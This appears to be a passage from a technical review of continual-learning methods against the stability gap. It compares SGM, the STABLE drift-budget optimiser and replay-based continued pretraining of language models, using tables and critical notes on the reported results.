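Suppose a network gives an image of a 2 the probabilities 0.50, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.04 for the digits 0 to 3, and the running average has the same values. The soft target is then about 0.15, 0.24, 0.59 and 0.02. Using this target instead of a one-hot label shrinks the gradient on the score for "2" from −0.94 to −0.53 and the gradient on the score for "0" from 0.50 to 0.35. The running average is also a slowly changing record of the network's answers, but it holds one entry per pair of classes and doesn't require a second network.

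Harun and Kanan measured the gap as an average shortfall:

shortfall = 1 − average of (accuracy during training / final accuracy of a jointly trained network)

The table shows this for old and new classes, along with final accuracy on all 1,365 classes. For new classes, the comparison is with the best accuracy any of the sequential learners reached. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Shortfall, old classes | Shortfall, new classes | Final accuracy |
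|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 2.8 | 39.3 | 67.7 |
| Output layer trained alone | 2.6 | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| Soft targets | 2.2 | 39.7 | 68.2 |
| New vectors from class averages | 2.4 | 9.7 | 69.2 |
| Old class vectors frozen | 2.6 | 37.6 | 67.9 |
| LoRA | 1.8 | 31.6 | 69.2 |
| All four parts (SGM) | 0.6 | 8.2 | 70.3 |
| Joint training | – | – | 70.7 |

LoRA reduced the old-class shortfall most, while the better starting vectors mainly sped up learning of the new classes. Freezing old class vectors helped by 0.2 points, but the evidence for it is weak because results varied by about as much between class orders. By this measure, the shortfall was already small with ordinary replay, averaging 2.0% over six orders, and SGM reduced it to 0.1%.

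Training only the output layer, with the features fixed, gave almost the same gap as ordinary replay, so feature drift isn't necessary for the gap in this setting. However, the output-layer run used a learning rate ten times higher, which may have made its gap larger.

The measure can also miss a short collapse, because Harun and Kanan tested every 50 updates for these figures and De Lange and colleagues saw accuracy collapse within ten. More frequent tests of recovery do favour SGM. It matched the joint network's ImageNet accuracy within 260 updates in the first session and within 80 in each of the others, while ordinary replay never reached 99% of that accuracy. But SGM also varied its learning rate during each session, using a schedule that normally starts low, and ordinary replay did not. A low initial rate could explain some of the difference.

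The benefit was larger when storage was limited. With 24,000 stored images, less than 1% of the data, adding SGM to DER++ cut the old-class shortfall from 20.9% to 8.6% and raised final accuracy from 44.7% to 56.0%.

Harun and Kanan report that SGM needed 16.7 times fewer updates and 31.9 times fewer arithmetic operations than joint training. The first figure is hard to reconstruct from the update counts they list, 12,500 for the joint network and 3,000 for SGM, which give a ratio of about 4. Both savings are relative to full retraining. SGM also depends on starting with a well-trained network, because LoRA leaves most weights unchanged.

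### An optimiser with a drift budget

Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, leave the loss and the network alone and change the optimiser. At each task boundary, their method saves the current weights as an anchor, θ*. It then lets the weights move about a distance τ, the drift budget, before it pulls harder. The gradient at each update is

gradient of the new task's loss + 2λ(θ − θ*)

Adam, the standard optimiser, turns this into a step. STABLE then measures the distance ρ between the new weights and the anchor, and adjusts the strength of the pull, λ:

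- if ρ > 1.05τ, λ ← λ + 0.03 × [ρ² − (1.05τ)² + average past excess]
- if ρ < 0.95τ, λ ← λ × [ρ² / (0.95τ)²]^0.03
- otherwise, λ stays the same

The average past excess is the mean amount by which ρ² has exceeded τ² so far in the task. It makes λ rise faster if the weights keep overshooting.

STABLE sets the budget τ from the sizes of the last updates on the first task. With the usual Adam settings, τ is about ten times the length of a typical update. In one run, τ was 0.203, and the weights were 0.08 to 0.10 from the anchor at the end of each task examined. At a distance of 0.09, λ falls by about 4.5% per update and halves in about 15 updates, which frees the network to finish learning the task.

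Like a snapshot teacher, the anchor preserves the network's state at the end of the previous task. But the anchor is a saved set of weights, so STABLE only has to subtract it from the current weights, whereas a teacher has to process images to produce targets. The anchor is also less selective than a teacher, because STABLE penalises weight changes in every direction equally, including harmless ones.

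### From weight drift to forgetting

Li and colleagues connect drift to forgetting through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other old class. They assume that, near the anchor, there is a constant C such that moving the weights by a distance d changes no class score by more than C × d, for any input. The correct score can then fall by at most Cd while a rival rises by at most Cd, so

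loss of margin ≤ 2C × distance from the anchor

If C is 1 and the correct class leads by 0.5, no movement shorter than 0.25 can change the answer.

The margin covers only classes learned before the boundary. An image from an old class can therefore be misclassified as a new one without violating the bound, and this is the most common error in class-incremental learning. The guarantee also covers only one task at a time. The anchor moves at every boundary, so 99 moves of 0.09 in the same direction could add up to 8.9, or 44 times the budget.

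In the experiments, the loss of margin within the budget stayed below a bound calculated from an estimated C. It also correlated strongly with forgetting (0.94 to 0.97 at three boundaries), as expected, since an image is misclassified once its margin becomes negative.

### Results against Adam

Li and colleagues tested long sequences with only two new classes per task and no replay. They froze a large pretrained image network and trained either LoRA matrices or prompts. The table gives final accuracy in percent. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A-100 contains photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

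| Sequence | LoRA, Adam | LoRA, STABLE | Prompts, Adam | Prompts, STABLE | LoRA, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | 0.7 | 73.1 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | 1.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-A-100, 50 tasks | 1.3 | 62.3 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 72.7 |

With LoRA, STABLE slightly outperformed the best of three specialised methods on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A-100, and led by about 4 points on CIFAR-100.

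The collapse under Adam makes STABLE's advantage with LoRA look larger than its advantage with prompts. All these networks used a kind of nearest-mean classifier, with each class's average computed when the network learned that class. Without old images, the networks couldn't update the old averages as the features moved. Some of Adam's near-zero accuracy may reflect outdated averages rather than lost information.

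Batch size also differed in some of the comparisons. On ImageNet-A-100, and for LoRA on ImageNet-R, STABLE used batches of 24 images and Adam used 128. But both LoRA runs on CIFAR-100 used 128, so batch size can't explain that result. In a separate test with CLIP and matched batches, STABLE raised accuracy on ten ImageNet-R tasks from 64.3% to 81.3%.

Much of the benefit comes from simply having an anchor. On ImageNet-A-100, a constant pull toward the anchor gave 56.4% accuracy at the best of six strengths, compared with 62.3% for STABLE. The same strength gave only 38.8% on ImageNet-R, where STABLE reached 73.1% without retuning. Keeping the weights within a fixed distance gave at most 54.6% on ImageNet-A-100. Clearing Adam's history at each boundary left accuracy near zero on ImageNet-R.

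### Does the pull come soon enough?

At the boundary, the weights are at the anchor, so the pull is zero, as with elastic weight consolidation. The pull per unit of distance then falls at first, because λ decreases while the weights are within the budget. If the first ten updates have the typical length and all point the same way, λ drops by about a third before the weights reach the budget. At twice the budget, with τ = 0.203, λ rises by only about 0.004 per update, not counting the term for past excess.

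This calculation suggests that STABLE can limit a long excursion but could miss a collapse that takes only ten updates. The recorded paths are consistent with this, since the distance rose sharply after each boundary that Li and colleagues examined and then came back down. Their results show less lasting forgetting, but they don't show how much shallower the temporary drop became, because Li and colleagues don't report minimum accuracy.

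### Language models that keep pretraining

*Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the 2024 paper on medical pretraining, adds repeated runs and a statistical test of the early drop. The same V-shaped curve appeared when the model trained on legal text. The paper reports the depth of the drop only in plots. The original OpenLlama-3B scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing, on three of the four medical tests, so most of the fall in its average probably came from the fourth, PubMedQA, where it started at 68.4%.

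The paper proposes three changes to the training data:

- Train on 5 billion tokens several times instead of on 50 billion once, so that the text soon stops being new.
- Choose the text that most resembles medical writing, as judged by a small language model.
- Keep the proportions of the original pretraining data, but replace the general web text, 82% of the total, with medical text.

The last change is a form of replay. With all three changes, average medical accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.7% after training on 20 billion tokens. It reached only 37.4% after one pass through all 50 billion tokens. Freezing the top five layers, an idea the paper takes from Harun and Kanan, raised it to 37.6%.

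The comparison with ordinary replay is less certain because the same four test scores appear for different runs in the two versions of the paper. The 2025 version reports their average, 39.5%, for a run of 50 billion tokens, 10 billion of them replayed. In the version that Guo and colleagues posted in 2024, the scores belong to a run of 20 billion tokens that combined replay with two of the proposed changes. The remedies also depend on knowing the original data. Llama-3-8B, whose data mixture is unknown, became slightly worse at the medical tests after this pretraining, though it did better than the alternatives once fine-tuned on them.

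Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, compared more remedies in one setting. They trained Llama 2 7B on Basque and tested whether it could still infer a simple pattern from examples, such as picking the largest number in a list. When they trained it on Basque text alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few steps and only partly recovered. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

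| Training | Pattern test | Basque questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 27.4 |
| Basque only | 20.1 | 28.9 |
| Basque with 20% English | 43.4 | 34.1 |
| English in the first 10% of steps only | 42.9 | 35.1 |
| Basque only, LoRA | 39.6 | 28.0 |
| Basque only, learning rate ten times lower | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Basque only, weight averaging | 42.7 | 34.9 |

Replay was needed only at the start, which is good evidence that the early steps cause the lasting damage. Without English data, the weights moved farther in the first ten steps than in the entire run with English. LoRA preserved the pattern ability, but the model barely improved at answering Basque questions.

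The averaging result is harder to interpret. After each step, the method replaces the working model's weights with a weighted average of the previous weights (92%) and the new ones (8%). As printed, this formula is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 12.5, yet dividing it by 10 worked much less well. The implementation may differ from the formula, or the learning-rate tests, which were preliminary, may have differed in some other way. For Arabic, the method averaged the weights only every ten steps, which is not equivalent to lowering the learning rate. The averaged model scored 42.8% on the pattern test, compared with 32.6% for replay and 23.8% for training on Arabic text alone.

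Later work has mostly confirmed that replay helps, but hasn't settled why the drop occurs. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, reports that mixing in 5–15% of earlier data consistently preserves general abilities, and says the drop still lacks an adequate theoretical explanation. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that loss rises sharply at the start of fine-tuning. Higher learning rates made this spike larger but led to a lower final loss, so a smaller initial spike isn't always better.

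### What the methods cost

The table compares the extra requirements of each method. Replay, where a method uses it, comes on top.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation | Needs the task boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow teacher | One copy of the trained weights | At least one forward pass per distilled image | No |
| SGM | A K × K table of average probabilities | Little, and fewer weights to train | Yes |
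| STABLE | One copy of the trained weights | A few operations per weight | Yes |
| Mixing in old text | Access to old or similar text | Part of the training budget | Only if mixing stops early |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a teacher that processes every training image once adds about a third to the compute used for training. The two-view method from Michel and colleagues uses two teacher passes per image, which adds about two thirds.

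STABLE's advantage is therefore mainly in computation. Its anchor holds only 0.44 million numbers in the LoRA experiments, but a slow teacher could share the frozen network and store just as few. If every weight were trainable, both would need a full copy of the network. SGM's table also takes up memory, with about 1.9 million entries for 1,365 classes, over a third of the number of weights in the network.

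A slow teacher has a clearer advantage when task boundaries are not given. STABLE needs them to determine when to save a new anchor, and SGM needs them to determine when to merge its LoRA matrices and freeze the old class vectors.

### Side-by-side tests

None of these studies compares SGM or STABLE with a moving-average teacher. Elhady and colleagues come closest to a common protocol, but they overwrite the working model with the average instead of using the average as a teacher.

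Both methods have been combined with a snapshot teacher through Learning without Forgetting. Adding SGM to Learning without Forgetting raised its final accuracy from 4.8% to 40.0%, still far below the 67.9% of ordinary replay. Adding STABLE raised it from 0.4% to 66.2% on 100 ImageNet-R tasks, but STABLE without the teacher reached 73.1%. On ten tasks, adding the teacher to STABLE left accuracy at about 75.8% and reduced forgetting from 6.1 to 4.4 points.

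On the long sequence of 100 tasks, STABLE combined better with replay than with the snapshot. Replaying 2,000 stored images raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 75.8%. The snapshot may have restricted learning too much because the anchor already limited changes to the weights. A slowly updated teacher would restrict learning less as the task went on, but Li and colleagues did not try one.
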